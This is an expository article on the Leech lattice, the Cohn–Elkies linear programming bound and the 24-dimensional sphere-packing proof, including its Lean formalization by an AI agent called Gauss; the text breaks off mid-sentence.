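# The Formalization of the 24-Dimensional Sphere-Packing Proof by Gauss

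## Sphere packing, the Leech lattice and proofs checked by computer

The sphere packing problem is to find how much of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is about 74 per cent, the density of oranges stacked in a greengrocer's pyramid. In 24 dimensions the densest packing has its balls at the points of the Leech lattice, an exceptionally symmetric arrangement that the British mathematician John Leech found in the 1960s. Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen D. Miller, Danylo Radchenko and Maryna Viazovska proved this in March 2016, one week after Viazovska had solved the eight-dimensional case on her own. In early 2026 Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., took about two weeks to translate the 24-dimensional proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere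 packing* (2026) presented this formal proof together with one for eight dimensions.

A point in 24-dimensional space is a list of 24 numbers. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squares of the 24 differences. A ball of radius r consists of all points within distance r of its centre. In engineering, a transmitter that sends 24 measurements at a time sends one point of this space, and noise on the line shifts the point a little. If the permitted messages are the centres of balls that do not overlap, and the noise shifts a point by less than the radius of a ball, the receiver can tell which message was sent. Cohn (2016) mentions this use in *A Conceptual Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, but justifies the subject mainly on the grounds that the best packings are remarkable objects in their own right.

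### Packings and density

A packing is a set of equal balls that may touch but whose interiors do not overlap, and it is determined by the balls' centres and common radius. Its density is the fraction of space that the balls cover. Because space is infinite, this fraction is defined as a limit, by computing the fraction covered within a large region around the origin and letting the region grow. For an irregular packing the fraction may oscillate without settling, so Cohn uses the *upper density*, roughly the highest value to which the fraction keeps returning. The optimal density in a given dimension is the smallest number that no packing's upper density exceeds. Using the upper density does not change the optimum, since by a theorem of Groemer there is a packing for which the limit exists and equals the optimal density. Removing finitely many balls does not affect density, so a densest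 packing with a million balls removed is still a densest packing.

The most important packings repeat. A *lattice* in n dimensions is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of n vectors that point in independent directions. In a lattice packing, the balls are centred at the points of one lattice, so every ball has the same surroundings. In a periodic packing, the balls are centred at the points of finitely many shifted copies of one lattice, like wallpaper whose repeating tile contains several flowers.

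In every dimension, periodic packings can come as close to the optimal density as one likes, though nobody knows whether one always reaches it. Such a packing can be made by cutting a large box out of an optimal packing, removing the balls that cross its walls, and repeating the box in all directions. The density lost at the walls becomes negligible as the box grows. An upper limit on density that holds for all periodic packings therefore holds for all packings. Lattice packings are not guaranteed to come this close to the optimum. Cohn notes that in ten dimensions, the best known periodic packing is more than 8 per cent denser than the best known lattice packing. Cohn and Kumar had already shown in 2004 that the Leech lattice is the densest *lattice* packing in 24 dimensions. The 2016 theorem is much stronger because it covers all packings, including disordered ones.

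In a lattice packing, the largest radius that avoids overlap is half the shortest distance between two lattice points. The density is the volume of one ball of this radius times the number of lattice points per unit of volume. In an even dimension n = 2k, a ball of radius r has volume πᵏr²ᵏ/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For k = 1, this is the area of a disc, πr².

### The E8 lattice

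In *The work of Maryna Viazovska*, Cohn (2022) builds the eight-dimensional lattice from a checkerboard lattice, D8, which consists of all points whose eight coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. D8 contains every other point of the cubic grid, and its nearest points, such as (0, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, 0, …, 0), are √2 apart.

Checkerboard lattices exist in every dimension, and their holes grow with the dimension. In n dimensions the point with all coordinates ½ lies at distance √(n/4) from the nearest lattice points. For n = 8 this distance is √2, the same as the spacing of the lattice, so a second copy of D8, shifted by (½, …, ½), fits into the holes without shrinking the balls. Together the two copies form E8, the set of points whose coordinates have an even sum and are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers. The origin has 240 nearest neighbours: 112 with two coordinates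 ±1 and the rest 0, and 128 with all coordinates ±½ and an even number of minus signs.

D8 has one point per two units of volume, and adding the second copy gives E8 one point per unit. Each sphere has radius √2/2, whose eighth power is 1/16, so the density is π⁴/(16 × 24) = π⁴/384, or about 0.2537.

### The Leech lattice

The construction in 24 dimensions also needs the binary Golay code, which Marcel Golay found in 1949. The code is a list of 4,096 words, each a string of 24 zeros and ones, and any two words differ in at least eight places. Adding two words place by place, with 1 + 1 = 0, always gives another word on the list. *Symmetries of K3 sigma models* (2011), a string theory paper that uses the code, sorts the words by their number of ones: one word has none, 759 have eight, 2,576 have twelve, 759 have sixteen and one has twenty-four. The positions of the ones in a word with eight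 ones form an *octad*. Any five of the 24 positions lie in exactly one octad. There are 42,504 ways to choose five positions, and each octad contains 56 of those choices, so there are 42,504 / 56 = 759 octads.

*Non-invertible defects from the Conway SCFT to K3 sigma models I* (2025) gives the usual coordinates. A point of the Leech lattice has the form (x₁, …, x₂₄)/√8, where the xᵢ are whole numbers that satisfy these conditions:

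1. Either all the xᵢ are even or all are odd.
2. In the even case their sum is a multiple of 8; in the odd case it is 4 more than a multiple of 8.
3. For each possible remainder on division by 4, the positions where xᵢ leaves that remainder are the positions of the ones in a Golay word.

These rules determine the shortest distance between two lattice points. The difference of two lattice points is also a lattice point, so we only need the shortest nonzero vector, the one with the smallest nonzero value of x₁² + … + x₂₄².

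If all the xᵢ are odd, every square is at least 1, so the sum of squares is at least 24. It equals 24 only when each xᵢ is 1 or −1. In that case, the positions of the −1s come from a Golay word, so their number w is a multiple of 4. The xᵢ then add up to 24 − 2w, a multiple of 8, which violates the second condition. The next smallest choice has one entry equal to ±3 and the rest equal to ±1, with sum of squares 9 + 23 = 32.

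Suppose instead that all the xᵢ are even. If some of them leave remainder 2 on division by 4, their positions come from a nonzero Golay word, so there are at least eight of them and the sum of squares is at least 8 × 4 = 32. If all the xᵢ are multiples of 4, a vector whose only nonzero entry is ±4 has the wrong sum, so the smallest allowed nonzero vectors have two entries ±4, which again gives 32. Dividing the xᵢ by √8 turns a sum of squares of 32 into a squared length of 4, so the shortest distance in the Leech lattice is 2.

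The same argument lists every vector of that length.

| Entries before division by √8 | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Two entries ±4, the rest 0 | 276 pairs of positions × 4 choices of sign | 1,104 |
| Eight entries ±2 on an octad, the rest 0 | 759 octads × 128 choices of sign with an even number of minuses | 97,152 |
| One entry ±3, the rest ±1 | 24 positions × 4,096 Golay words, which fix the signs | 98,304 |

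The total is 196,560, and *The Leech Lattice*, a web page by the mathematician Mark Ronan, gives the same breakdown. Each ball in the packing touches 196,560 others, the most possible in 24 dimensions.

Calculating the density also requires the number of lattice points per unit of volume. Among all whole-number vectors, one in 2²⁴ has only even entries. Of these, one in 2¹² has the remainders the Golay code permits, because 2¹² of the 2²⁴ possible patterns are Golay words. That leaves one vector in 2³⁶. The condition on the sum removes half of these, but including the odd vectors adds the same number back. Dividing by √8 in each of the 24 directions shrinks volumes by a factor of 8¹², which is also 2³⁶, so the Leech lattice has exactly one point per unit of volume.

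With shortest distance 2 the balls have radius 1, and the density is the volume of a single ball of radius 1:

π¹²/12! ≈ 924,269/479,001,600 ≈ 0.00193.

The Leech lattice packing fills less than a fifth of one per cent of space, compared with 25 per cent for E8, because balls occupy very little of a high-dimensional space however they are arranged. The cubic grid in 24 dimensions also has one point per unit of volume, but its balls have radius ½, half that of the balls in the Leech lattice packing. The Leech lattice packing is therefore 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as dense. Record densities generally fall as the dimension rises, but in the table in Cohn's 2016 article, the entry for dimension 24 is slightly higher than the one for dimension 23.

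E8 and the Leech lattice are both *even unimodular*, which means that they have one point per unit of volume, the inner product of any two vectors is a whole number, and every squared length is even. In E8 the distances between points are √2, √4, √6 and so on. The Leech lattice has the same distances except √2, which is why its balls can be so large. De Laat and Vallentin report in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016) that E8 is the only even unimodular lattice in eight dimensions and that there are 24 such lattices in 24 dimensions. John Conway showed in 1969 that the Leech lattice is the only one of the 24 without vectors of length √2.

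### The solved dimensions

Mathematicians have established the optimal density in five dimensions.

| Dimension | A densest packing | Density | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intervals laid end to end | 1 | Immediate |
| 2 | Hexagonal lattice | π/√12 ≈ 0.9069 | Thue, 1892; Fejes Tóth, 1940 |
| 3 | The pyramid of oranges | π/√18 ≈ 0.7405 | Hales, 1998 |
| 8 | E8 lattice | π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537 | Viazovska, 2016 |
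| 24 | Leech lattice | π¹²/12! ≈ 0.00193 | Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska, 2016 |

The plane has two entries because de Laat and Vallentin credit Thue with the first solution and Fejes Tóth with the first rigorous proof. Much less is known about the dimensions without an entry. Cohn (2025) reports in *Sphere packing and the magic dimensions 8 and 24* that the best upper limit in dimension 36 was 52 times the density of the best known packing, and that this ratio grows exponentially with the dimension. The best general upper limit he cites for high dimensions dates from 1978. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made an advance in sphere packing. Murtagh describes the advance in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish* as breaking a 48-year-old barrier.

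Dimension 4 may become the sixth dimension in which the sphere-packing problem is solved. The checkerboard lattice D4 has density π²/16, about 0.6169, and the reference page *Sphere packing density in R⁴* lists 0.6444 as the best upper bound. In August 2026, Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026) offered a proof that D4 is optimal in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4*. They consider the Voronoi cell of each ball of radius 1, the region nearer to that ball's centre than to any other, and argue that every cell has volume at least 8. Since a four-dimensional ball of radius 1 has volume π²/2, this would limit the density to at most π²/16. However, one step infers that a function keeps increasing from slopes computed at 500 sample points, which cannot by themselves rule out a decrease between those points. A September 2026 version, whose authors include the same three, instead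 uses the number of contacts of a cell.

Another reason for caution is an earlier paper that the three posted in June, *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 7* (2026). It relies on the linear programming bound, the 2003 method behind the results in dimensions 8 and 24. Its conclusion requires the bound to be exact in dimension 7, but Cohn wrote in a 2022 article that above dimension 2 the bound seems to be exact only in dimensions 8 and 24. Dimension 4 should be counted as open until specialists have worked through the four-dimensional argument.

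### Kepler's conjecture and the first formal proof

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres in three dimensions is denser than the pyramid used to stack oranges. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It is more than 300 pages long and relies heavily on computer calculation. De Laat and Vallentin explain that the problem is hard partly because infinitely many packings share the optimal density, so the proof cannot single out one of them. The referees spent years checking the proof but could not finish, and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct.

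Hales responded in 2003 by starting Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof for *proof assistants*. These are programs that accept an argument only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Hales and his collaborators used two of them, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished in 2014.

Comparing Flyspeck's eleven years with Gauss's two weeks is not a fair way to measure the difference between people and AI, because the 2016 proofs are much shorter than Hales's. Cohn recalls that several people understood Viazovska's argument within days of its appearance. Gauss also started the 24-dimensional case straight after the eight-dimensional one. Flyspeck did show that a proof assistant can check a major theorem about sphere packing from beginning to end, including the computer calculations.

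### Lean and the vocabulary of formalization

Lean is a newer proof assistant and also a programming language. A complete theorem in it can be very short:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ∣ a) (hb : 2 ∣ b) :
    2 ∣ a + b := by
  exact dvd_add ha hb
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions: a and b are integers, `ha` is a proof that 2 divides a, and `hb` is a proof that 2 divides b. The second line states the conclusion, that 2 divides a + b. The third line proves it by applying an existing theorem, `dvd_add`, to the two assumptions. (This little fact is the reason why the sum of two points of the checkerboard lattice D8 is again a point of D8.)

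From these lines Lean builds a proof with every step explicit and passes it to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each finished proof. If someone changes the conclusion to "4 divides a + b", the third line no longer proves it and Lean reports an error. The rest of Lean, including its tools for finding proofs automatically, only prepares material for the kernel, so a bug in those tools may waste time but does not make a false theorem pass. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

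An author who does not yet have a proof can write `sorry` in place of the third line. Lean then issues a warning but lets other theorems use the statement as if it were proved. This is convenient while the work is in progress, but a proof with even one `sorry` is incomplete, and the missing step may be the hardest. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and the list shows whether its proof, or any result it depends on, uses `sorry`. A finished development contains no `sorry` and is called *sorry-free*.

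The theorem `dvd_add` comes from *Mathlib*, the shared library of mathematics that hundreds of contributors have formalized in Lean. A new project can use whatever Mathlib contains but has to formalize the rest, including the properties of the Leech lattice. On paper, these take a few paragraphs of arithmetic with remainders. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) uses Lean to construct the lattice from the Golay code and prove that it is even and unimodular, with minimum squared length 4.

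Printed proofs also leave many details to the reader, such as justifying the exchange of a sum and an integral or checking an inequality that "clearly" holds. So before a large formalization, mathematicians often write a *blueprint*, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the proof into small steps and records how they depend on each other. Contributors can then work on different steps at the same time, using `sorry` as a placeholder for anything still missing.

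*Autoformalization* is the use of AI to translate written mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Gauss does this, though AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes the sphere-packing work as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI tools. The kernel rejects wrong proofs, whatever their origin, but it can't detect a wrong definition. If the Lean code for "density" described some other quantity, the kernel would still accept a valid proof, but the theorem would be about that other quantity. Someone who wants to rely on the result doesn't have to read the proof, but does have to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, including the definition of a packing.

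## From the 2003 linear programming bound to the uniqueness of the Leech lattice

The Leech lattice packing has density π¹²/12!, so solving the sphere packing problem in 24 dimensions means showing that no packing is denser. The 2016 proof gets this upper limit from the *linear programming bound*, a theorem that Cohn and Elkies proved in their 2003 paper *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*. They showed that a single function satisfying certain sign conditions, called the *auxiliary function*, limits the density of every packing in its dimension.

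### The theorem

The theorem concerns a function f, which assigns a real number to each point of n-dimensional space, and a second function f̂, the *Fourier transform* of f. Write x·y for the inner product x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, and e(s) for the complex number cos 2πs + i sin 2πs. As s grows by 1, e(s) goes once round the circle of radius 1. It equals 1 exactly when s is a whole number, and e(s + t) = e(s)e(t). The Fourier transform is

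f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e(−x·y) dx,

where x runs over the whole space. For a fixed y, e(x·y) is a wave that oscillates as x moves in the direction of y, and f̂(y) measures how much of this wave f contains. At y = 0 the wave is constant, so f̂(0) is simply the integral of f.

Cohn and Elkies require f and f̂ to decay: for some δ > 0, both |f(x)| and |f̂(x)| must stay below a constant times (1 + |x|)⁻ⁿ⁻ᵟ. Suppose that there is also a number r > 0 such that

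1. f(0) = f̂(0) > 0,
2. f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r, and
3. f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then no sphere packing in n dimensions has density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

*The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the 2016 proof, states the theorem for Schwartz functions. These are infinitely differentiable and, along with all their derivatives, shrink faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. In 24 dimensions a ball of radius 1 has volume π¹²/12!, so an auxiliary function with r = 2 would settle the problem.

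In one dimension a suitable function is easy to find. Let f(x) = 1 − |x| between −1 and 1, and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. Its graph is a triangle of height 1 and area 1, so f(0) = f̂(0) = 1. Its Fourier transform is (sin πy / πy)², which is never negative, and f(x) ≤ 0 when |x| ≥ 1. A one-dimensional "ball" of radius ½ is an interval of length 1, so the theorem limits the density to 1, which is the true answer. The same construction in higher dimensions also gives a limit of 1, which is useless there.

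Linear programming means optimizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The three conditions are linear in f, and the search for the smallest r can be put in that form. The conditions also do not depend on direction, so averaging f over all rotations preserves them. It is therefore enough to search among *radial* functions, whose value depends only on the distance |x|. From here on, f(2) means the value of f at distance 2.

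The idea has roots in coding theory, where Philippe Delsarte used similar inequalities to bound the size of error-correcting codes. D. V. Gorbachev independently found essentially the same theorem about packings. The first proof, which Cohn published separately in *New upper bounds on sphere packings II* (2002), was more complicated than the one below.

### Poisson summation

The proof needs one identity, which relates the sum of f over a lattice to the sum of f̂ over another lattice. Let Λ be a lattice and let V be the volume of space per lattice point. The *dual lattice* consists of all points y for which y·x is a whole number for every x in Λ. It has volume 1/V per point, so a fine lattice has a coarse dual. The *Poisson summation formula* is

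Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y),

where x runs over Λ and y over the dual lattice.

To see why it holds, fix a vector t and consider F(t) = Σ f(x + t), with x again running over Λ. Moving t by a lattice vector only reorders the terms, so F repeats along the lattice. A repeating function of this kind is a sum of waves that repeat in the same way, and the wave e(y·t) does so exactly when y lies in the dual lattice. Its coefficient is the average of F(t)e(−y·t) over one cell of the lattice, a region of volume V whose shifted copies fill space. The sum over x joins these copies into the whole of space, so the average equals the integral of f(t)e(−y·t) over all of space, divided by V. That is f̂(y)/V, and therefore

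Σ f(x + t) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y) e(y·t).

Setting t = 0 gives the Poisson formula. The decay condition in the theorem ensures that both sums converge and agree.

The triangle function provides a check. For the lattice of multiples of ½, the points 0, ½ and −½ contribute 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and all others contribute nothing. The dual lattice consists of the even numbers, and V = ½. Since f̂ is 1 at 0 and vanishes at every other integer, the right side is 1/½ = 2, which matches the left side.

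### Proof of the bound

For a lattice packing, in the version that Cohn gave in 2016, the proof has four steps.

1. Scale the lattice so that its shortest distance is r, which does not change the density. The balls then have radius r/2, and the density is the volume of one such ball divided by V. It remains to show that V ≥ 1.
2. On the left side of the Poisson formula, x = 0 contributes f(0). Every other lattice point has |x| ≥ r and contributes zero or less. The left side is therefore at most f(0).
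3. On the right side no term is negative, and y = 0 contributes f̂(0)/V. The right side is therefore at least f̂(0)/V.
4. Hence f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V. Since f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive, V ≥ 1.

A periodic packing has its centres at N shifted copies of a lattice Λ, with shifts t₁, …, t_N. We can scale the packing so that no two centres are closer than r. If a fundamental cell of Λ has volume V, the density is N/V times the volume of a ball of radius r/2. The aim is now to prove V ≥ N.

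Apply the shifted formula with t = tⱼ − tₖ, and add up the results for all N² choices of j and k. On the right, each f̂(y) appears multiplied by the sum of all the products e(y·tⱼ)e(−y·tₖ). This double sum factors. If S(y) denotes e(y·t₁) + … + e(y·t_N), it equals S(y) times its complex conjugate, which is |S(y)|². The result is

Σ f(x + tⱼ − tₖ) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y) |S(y)|²,

where the left side runs over all x in Λ and all pairs j, k.

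Each vector x + tⱼ − tₖ is the difference between two centres. It is zero only if j = k and x = 0, which happens N times, and otherwise its length is at least r. The left side is therefore at most N f(0). No term on the right is negative, and S(0) = N, so the right side is at least N² f̂(0)/V. Hence N f(0) ≥ N² f̂(0)/V, so V ≥ N.

The limit applies to every packing, including disordered ones. If some packing exceeded it, the large-box construction would produce a periodic packing close enough in density to exceed it too, which the argument above rules out.

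The proof starts from an exact identity and keeps only the terms at the origin, because the other terms depend on the packing and the proof cannot assume anything about it. The bound is exact only if all the dropped terms are zero.

### What equality demands in 24 dimensions

Suppose that some f satisfies the conditions with r = 2, and apply the lattice argument to the Leech lattice. Here V = 1. The lattice is also its own dual: all its inner products are whole numbers, so it lies inside its dual, and both have one point per unit of volume. The argument becomes

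f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) = Σ f̂(y) ≥ f̂(0).

The two ends are equal, so both inequalities must be equalities. The terms dropped on the left are all zero or negative and add up to zero, so each is zero. The same reasoning applies on the right. The nonzero vectors of the Leech lattice have lengths √4, √6, √8 and so on, so both f and f̂ must vanish at √(2k) for k = 2, 3, 4, ….

The sign conditions determine how the functions behave at these points. Beyond distance 2, f may touch zero but not cross it, so its zeros at √6, √8 and all later lengths have even order and are normally double. Since f̂ may not cross zero anywhere, its zeros at all these lengths, including 2, have even order. f changes sign for the last time at distance 2. If it were already zero or negative from some slightly smaller distance onward, the theorem would hold with a smaller r and give an upper bound below the density of the Leech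 lattice packing, which is impossible.

About R²/2 of these zeros lie within distance R, whereas a function whose Fourier transform vanishes outside some ball can have at most about a constant times R zeros in that range. Cohn and Elkies concluded that neither f nor f̂ can vanish outside a ball, which excludes constructions like the triangle function. The uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis also makes it hard to give both f and f̂ the required zeros, although it is easy to give them to either one alone.

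The corresponding conditions in eight dimensions are r = √2 and zeros at √(2k) for k = 1, 2, 3, …. In 2003 Cohn and Elkies conjectured that suitable functions exist in dimensions 2, 8 and 24. They had numerical evidence and a precedent. In 1979 Odlyzko and Sloane, and independently Levenshtein, had used linear programming bounds to show that the greatest number of equal balls that can touch a central one is exactly 240 in dimension 8 and 196,560 in dimension 24.

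### How close people came before 2016

Without the exact function, mathematicians used approximations of the form p(|x|²) exp(−π|x|²), where p is a polynomial. The Fourier transform of such a function has the same form with another polynomial, so a computer can handle both. Cohn and Elkies chose the polynomials to have double zeros at eleven positions and used a computer search to adjust these positions to make r as small as possible. They checked the result in exact arithmetic, so the bound is a theorem even though the search was not guaranteed to find the best function.

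| Bound in 24 dimensions | How far a packing might exceed the Leech lattice's density |
|---|---|
| Rogers, the best before 2003 | 27 per cent |
| Cohn and Elkies, 2003 | 0.071 per cent |
| Cohn and Kumar, published 2009 | 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰, as a fraction |
| Cohn and Miller, March 2016 | Less than about 10⁻⁵⁰, by floating-point computation |

The last entry comes from Cohn and Miller's *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24* (2016), dated one day after Viazovska posted her eight-dimensional proof. They first put the zeros exactly at the lengths of the lattice vectors, but as the number of zeros grew, the functions did not converge and eventually changed sign in the wrong places. Leaving the inner two-thirds of the zeros where they were and moving the rest outwards worked much better. They did not verify the resulting bounds in exact arithmetic, but thought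 their floating-point calculations left no reasonable doubt. Such bounds could not finish the proof, however close they came, because a polynomial times a Gaussian has only finitely many zeros and equality requires infinitely many.

In *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices*, Cohn and Kumar used a nearly sharp bound to prove that no other lattice in 24 dimensions is as dense as the Leech lattice. Their auxiliary function uses a polynomial of degree 803 and achieves r = 2(1 + 6.851 × 10⁻³²), where the ideal is r = 2. Raising the factor in parentheses to the 24th power shows that any packing, lattice or not, can be denser than the Leech lattice by a factor of at most 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰.

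If a lattice is at least as dense as the Leech lattice and is scaled to one point per unit of volume, its nonzero vectors have length at least 2. In the Poisson formula for such a lattice, f can add at most about 1.644 × 10⁻³⁰ to the left side beyond f(0) = 1, so no vector can have a length at which f is appreciably negative. Every nonzero vector therefore has length very close to 2, √6 or √8, or else at least roughly √10. Other bounds show that the number of vectors of length close to 2 is at most 196,560 and greater than 196,559, so it is exactly 196,560.

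Cohn and Kumar then showed that the angles between these 196,560 vectors nearly match those in the Leech lattice, and that the pattern of which pairs form which angles is exactly the same. From this they obtained a basis whose inner products are nearly those of a basis of the Leech lattice. Earlier work had shown that the Leech lattice is a strict local optimum, meaning that any small enough change that produces a different lattice lowers the density. The given lattice was close enough for this to apply, so it had to be the Leech lattice. The calculations took less than an hour on a personal computer.

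The argument depends on the lattice structure, because a lattice looks the same from each of its points and a basis determines all of it. In a general packing, the surroundings can differ from ball to ball, so the tiny margin remained until 2016, when an exact auxiliary function closed it.

### Why equality leads to a lattice

In Section 8 of their 2003 paper, Cohn and Elkies showed that an exact function f can identify the optimal periodic packings as well as bound the density, provided that its only zeros at distance 2 or more are at √(2k).

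A periodic packing of the greatest possible density, with balls of radius 1 and a centre at the origin, has one centre per unit of volume, so V = N. The identity for periodic packings then has N f(0) on the left and N f̂(0) on the right, and these cancel. The remaining terms on the left are all zero or negative, and those on the right are all zero or positive, so every one of them must be zero. The distance between any two centres is therefore a zero of f. The extra assumption on f leaves only √4, √6, √8 and so on, so all squared distances between centres are even whole numbers.

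This already determines much of the structure. If x and y are centres, their squared lengths are also even, because these are squared distances from the centre at the origin. From the identity

x·y = (|x|² + |y|² − |x − y|²)/2

it follows that x·y is a whole number. Now let L be the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of centres. Inner products in L are again whole numbers and squared lengths are again even, so distinct points of L cannot come arbitrarily close together, and L is a lattice.

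It remains to show that L contains no points besides the centres. For any basis of L, the determinant of the matrix of inner products is the square of the volume per point. This determinant is a positive whole number, so L has at most one point per unit of volume. The centres all belong to L and already supply one point per unit of volume. Because the packing is periodic, any extra point of L would recur in every repeating cell, and L would have more than one point per unit of volume.

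The periodic packing is therefore a lattice packing. Its lattice is even and unimodular, and it contains no vector of squared length 2 because the balls have radius 1.

### Why that lattice must be the Leech lattice

Hans-Volker Niemeier found the 24 even unimodular lattices in 24 dimensions by a long calculation in his 1968 dissertation. According to the lecture notes *The Niemeier lattices* (2019), 23 of them contain enough vectors of squared length 2 to span all 24 dimensions, and the other, the Leech lattice, contains none. The list can be checked independently with a formula of Minkowski and Siegel, which gives the sum of 1/(number of symmetries) over all such lattices. The 24 lattices on the list add up to this total, so none is missing.

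The uniqueness argument needs only the last entry on this list, for which Conway (1969) gave a much shorter proof in *A characterisation of Leech's lattice*. Let L be any even unimodular lattice in 24 dimensions without vectors of squared length 2. Conway first counts the vectors of L by length. The function that encodes these counts is a *modular form*, a function on the upper half of the complex plane that transforms by fixed rules under certain symmetries. Poisson summation, applied to Gaussians, provides one of the rules. In this case, the counts for squared lengths 0 and 2, which are one and zero, determine all the others. Hence L has 196,560 vectors of squared length 4, 16,773,120 of squared length 6 and 398,034,000 of squared length 8.

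Next, we put two vectors of L in the same class if their difference is twice a vector of L. Each of the 24 coefficients with respect to a basis can be even or odd, so there are 2²⁴ classes. Suppose that x and y lie in the same class, that y is neither x nor −x, and that both have squared length at most 8. Then x + y and x − y are each twice a nonzero vector of L, so each has squared length at least 4 × 4 = 16. But their squared lengths add up to 2|x|² + 2|y|², which is at most 32. So x and y both have squared length 8, and they are perpendicular.

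A class can therefore contain one opposite pair of vectors of squared length 4 or 6, or up to 24 mutually perpendicular pairs of squared length 8. The number of classes that contain these vectors or the zero vector is at least

1 + 196,560/2 + 16,773,120/2 + 398,034,000/48 = 16,777,216,

which is exactly 2²⁴. There is no room for more classes, so each class with vectors of squared length 8 must contain the full 24 perpendicular pairs. A later proof of uniqueness, in *The Leech lattice and other lattices*, relies on the same count.

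The 24 perpendicular pairs in one such class can serve as coordinate axes. We write the vectors of L as (x₁, …, x₂₄)/√8, as in the earlier construction of the Leech lattice. Each vector in the class then has a single nonzero entry, ±8. Since these vectors lie in the same class, half the sum or difference of any two is also in L, which gives all vectors with two entries ±4 and the rest 0. Every vector of L has whole-number inner products with these, so its entries are whole numbers that are either all even or all odd.

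Each vector of L with even entries gives a binary word that marks the positions where the entry leaves remainder 2 on division by 4. These words form a code. If a nonzero word has w marks, adding vectors with two entries ±4 to the original vector produces a vector of L with w entries ±2 and the rest 0. Its squared length, 4w/8 = w/2, must be even and at least 4, so w is a multiple of 4 and at least 8. The code has 2¹² words because L has one point per unit of volume. The Golay code is the only code with these properties, up to the order of the positions.

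Only the signs and the odd vectors remain to be determined. Reversing some coordinate axes puts the even vectors in the standard form, in which the entries add up to a multiple of 8. Up to adding even vectors of L, there are then two candidates for an odd vector. The one with all entries equal to 1 is ruled out because its squared length is 24/8 = 3, which is not even. The other has one entry −3 and 23 entries 1, with squared length 32/8 = 4. Adding it to the even vectors gives the remaining half of the Leech lattice.

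In eight dimensions this last stage is simpler, because E8 is the only even unimodular lattice there. Böröczky, Radchenko and Ramos (2023), in *A quantitative stability result for the sphere packing problem in dimensions 8 and 24*, credit this result to Louis Mordell. The number of vectors of each length follows from there being one vector of length zero, so no separate step is needed to exclude short vectors. The analogue of Conway's sum is 1 + 240/2 + 2,160/16 = 256 = 2⁸. In 24 dimensions that step is essential, because the other 23 even unimodular lattices also have one point per unit of volume but a shortest distance of √2. Their balls therefore have radius √2/2, and their packings are only 1/4,096 as dense as the Leech lattice packing.

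### What the density theorem needs and what uniqueness needs

The density theorem requires only an auxiliary function with r = 2, the linear programming bound, and a lattice with one point per unit of volume and shortest distance 2. Uniqueness depends on whether f has additional zeros and whether another lattice shares the properties of the Leech lattice. Cohn and Elkies pointed out that it does not require any knowledge of the zeros of f̂.

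Cohn and colleagues include both results in their main theorem, but almost all of their paper concerns the auxiliary function. They cover uniqueness in one sentence, which refers to Section 8 of the 2003 paper for the case where f has no other zeros at distance 2 or more. Section 8 cites a standard reference book for the characterization of the Leech lattice. A mathematician can follow these references in an afternoon, but a formal proof of uniqueness would have to prove the cited results or state them as assumptions.

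Uniqueness also holds only among periodic packings. One could fill half of space with the Leech lattice packing and the other half with a rotated copy, leaving out the balls that overlap at the boundary. The gap takes up a vanishing share of a large region, so the density is still optimal. Böröczky and colleagues showed that in a periodic packing of nearly optimal density, most windows of a suitable size contain a slightly distorted piece of the Leech lattice, with a small proportion of balls missing. They prove this by using the exact auxiliary function to measure how close the distances between centres must be to the function's zeros.

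## March 2016: building the auxiliary function in 24 dimensions

In early March 2016, mathematicians knew where the auxiliary function in 24 dimensions and its Fourier transform had to vanish, and could compute both to about fifty decimal places, but they had no formula. On Monday 14 March, Viazovska posted one for the corresponding function in eight dimensions. She built that function from modular forms (Viazovska 2017, *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*).

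In an interview with de Laat and Vallentin, Miller described how his group found the 24-dimensional function. They saw Viazovska's paper on Tuesday morning, and by Wednesday they had rewritten her modular forms as quotients and knew what properties the forms for 24 dimensions would need. On Thursday they had a small space of candidates and a program to search it. They found one half of the function that night and the other half on Friday morning. The five authors posted their proof on Monday 21 March.

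Earlier numerical work made the search quicker. Cohn and Miller had noticed that some decimals in their approximations looked like simple fractions. If f(0) = 1, for example, the Taylor series of f seemed to begin 1 − (14347/5460)r², where r is the distance from the origin. A candidate formula had to reproduce such fractions exactly.

### Two eigenfunctions and a sine factor

For a radial function, taking the Fourier transform twice gives back the original function. Any radial f is therefore the sum of (f + f̂)/2, which the transform leaves unchanged, and (f − f̂)/2, which it negates. These are *eigenfunctions* of the Fourier transform, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. Wherever f and f̂ both vanish, so do the two eigenfunctions. The task therefore splits into finding an eigenfunction of each kind, separately, with the right roots.

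Gaussians connect this task with modular forms. For a complex number z with positive imaginary part, consider the function exp(πi|x|²z). At z = it it is the bell curve exp(−πt|x|²), which gets narrower as t grows. Its Fourier transform in 24 dimensions is

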